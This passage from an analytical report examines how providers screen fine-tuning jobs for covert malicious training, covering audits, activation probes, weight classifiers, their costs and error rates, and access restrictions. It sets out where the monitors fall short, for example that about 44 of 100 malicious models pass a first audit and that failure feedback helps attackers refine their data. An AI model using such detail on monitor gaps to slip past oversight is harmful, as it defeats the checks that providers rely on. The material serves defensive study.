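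In their descriptions, neither company mentions activations or weights, or says that its tests use prompts in the form found in the training data. Both may do more than they publish, since a detailed description would help attackers. Inspecting activations is practical at scale, because Anthropic already runs probes in its products to look for planted instructions.

Some practices that help a fine-tuning service's honest customers also help attackers. A customer needs to know which categories failed in order to fix the data, but an attacker can use the same information to improve the next attempt. Microsoft doesn't charge for a training run if it blocks the resulting model, so a blocked attack costs the attacker nothing. Egler and colleagues paid OpenAI an average of $120 per job.

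Customers complain about false alarms, though outsiders can't check whether their data was harmless. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a file as unsafe for every GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o model, even though the same file had trained GPT-3.5 without trouble and OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged nothing in it. If this is right, OpenAI's screening includes more than the public tool. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a model fine-tuned on their dataset passed OpenAI's safety check, but a later one trained on the same data with identical settings failed. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this, so the cause was probably a fault in the service.

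### Who still offers fine-tuning

Fine-tuning access to the strongest models has narrowed. In January 2024, Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered fine-tuning to customers or had announced plans to do so. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs in January 2027.

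Microsoft still offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models, with limits. Customers had until 31 March 2026 to start fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and Microsoft plans to run the resulting models until 31 March 2027. In May, Microsoft (2026) made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available to customers it approves. In this method, the model learns from scores on its own answers instead of copying examples. Egler and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so their detection rate may not apply to reinforcement fine-tuning. GPT-5 is also no longer new, and OpenAI will remove the original version from its own service on 11 December.

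Google still offers fine-tuning of recent Gemini models. The evidence that Amazon still offers fine-tuning is weaker. Tessl (2026), a software company, wrote after OpenAI's announcement in May that enterprise customers could still fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

Thinking Machines Lab has the most open service, Tinker, which has let anyone sign up without a waitlist since December 2025 (*Tinker*). Customers can train open-weight models with between 4 billion and a trillion parameters, and they write their own training loop, including the loss function (*One Year of Tinker*, 2026). This gives them more control than a service that accepts only examples. The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids using the models for weapons, malware and many other harms, and forbids circumventing their safeguards, but doesn't describe how the company would detect a breach.

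### What the checks cost

Egler and colleagues' auditor, which had access to the data and the models, took several minutes and cost about $1 per audit, less than 1% of the price of an average fine-tuning job. Auditing all 100,000 jobs would cost about $100,000, while the customers would pay $12 million for training.

The stronger version of the audit, which uses all the tools, costs more, though the researchers don't say how much. Running the benchmark on both models takes 660 answers and 660 calls to a judge, and another model has to read the whole training file. Ten simple audits followed by an eleventh that reviews them would probably cost at least $11, which is still under a tenth of the price of the job. That version caught about half of the attacks without a false alarm.

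A probe takes almost no compute to run. Youstra and colleagues' probe multiplies 8,192 numbers by learned weights once per prompt, while the model it monitors does roughly 70 billion multiplications per token. Building the probe takes far more compute, because the provider has to fine-tune models on various codes and benign tasks to get training data. The probe also judges every prompt, so mistakes add up. At a 1% false positive rate, an honest customer who sends 10,000 prompts a day would trigger 100 false alarms a day. Youstra and colleagues describe their probe's false positive rates as "low to moderate".

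A weight check also takes little computing, but it needs examples to learn from. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained their classifier on 500 adapters for each original model. At $120 per adapter, a set that size would cost $60,000, although a provider would pay less than its customers do.

Human review could easily cost more than any of these. If a reviewer needs two hours per flag, the 1,055 flags from auditing every job once would take about 2,100 hours, roughly a year of one person's work.

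### A sensible order

The low price of an audit means that a provider has little reason to save it for suspicious jobs. The reason to run checks in stages is to avoid false alarms, which suggests an order like this:

1. Before training, have a strong model read the whole file and compare it with earlier uploads from the same account and related ones. This stops open attacks before anyone pays for training.
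2. After training, audit every model, using the file to work out what form of prompt to test.
3. If the auditor flags a model, look for different evidence in its weights and activations, and compare it with benign fine-tunes of the same original. Then repeat the audit with another auditor.
4. If the evidence still points to an attack, ask the customer what the data is for and have a person decide.
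5. Run a probe on every model in use, including those that passed, and combine its results for each account.

With the hypothetical weight check from earlier, a person would review about 150 jobs instead of 1,055. The probe is necessary because 44 of the 100 malicious models would pass the first audit, and the weight check would miss a few of the others.

The provider should also measure its own error rates. It could submit test attacks to see how many get through, and fully investigate a random sample of unflagged jobs. Otherwise it would know only about the attacks it had caught.

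### Limiting fine-tuning to trusted customers

Stanford HAI argues that letting customers fine-tune a model fundamentally conflicts with the safeguards built into it. If detectors miss nearly half of attacks, the most effective measure may be to admit fewer attackers. Suppose identity checks and an approval process kept out 90 of the 100 attackers and no honest customers. The auditor would then miss about four attacks instead of 44, a larger improvement than any second test achieved in the example above.

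The flags would become less reliable, though. Only about one in 180 would be correct, because so few attackers would remain. The provider would also know more about each customer, which should help it dismiss false alarms. For instance, protein data from a known biotechnology company is less suspicious than the same file from a new account.

Approval helps honest customers only if later checks take it into account. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes an organisation that Microsoft had already allowed to change its content filters. Its training job still failed because the data contained violent content, which it needed for its classifier.

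Restrictions also exclude people with good reasons to fine-tune. In a forum thread about OpenAI's closure, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one user says that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gives fictional characters a consistent personality, which prompts and retrieved documents can't do well enough. Users like this, new companies with no track record, and outside safety researchers may all find it hard to qualify as trusted customers. Egler and colleagues trained all 13 of their models through OpenAI's public service, and without such access, outsiders can't check whether a provider's defences work.

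Some excluded customers and some attackers will move to open models, some of which are very large. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes one with 975 billion parameters. Restricting access to a closed model therefore prevents only the harm that an attacker couldn't do with the best open model.
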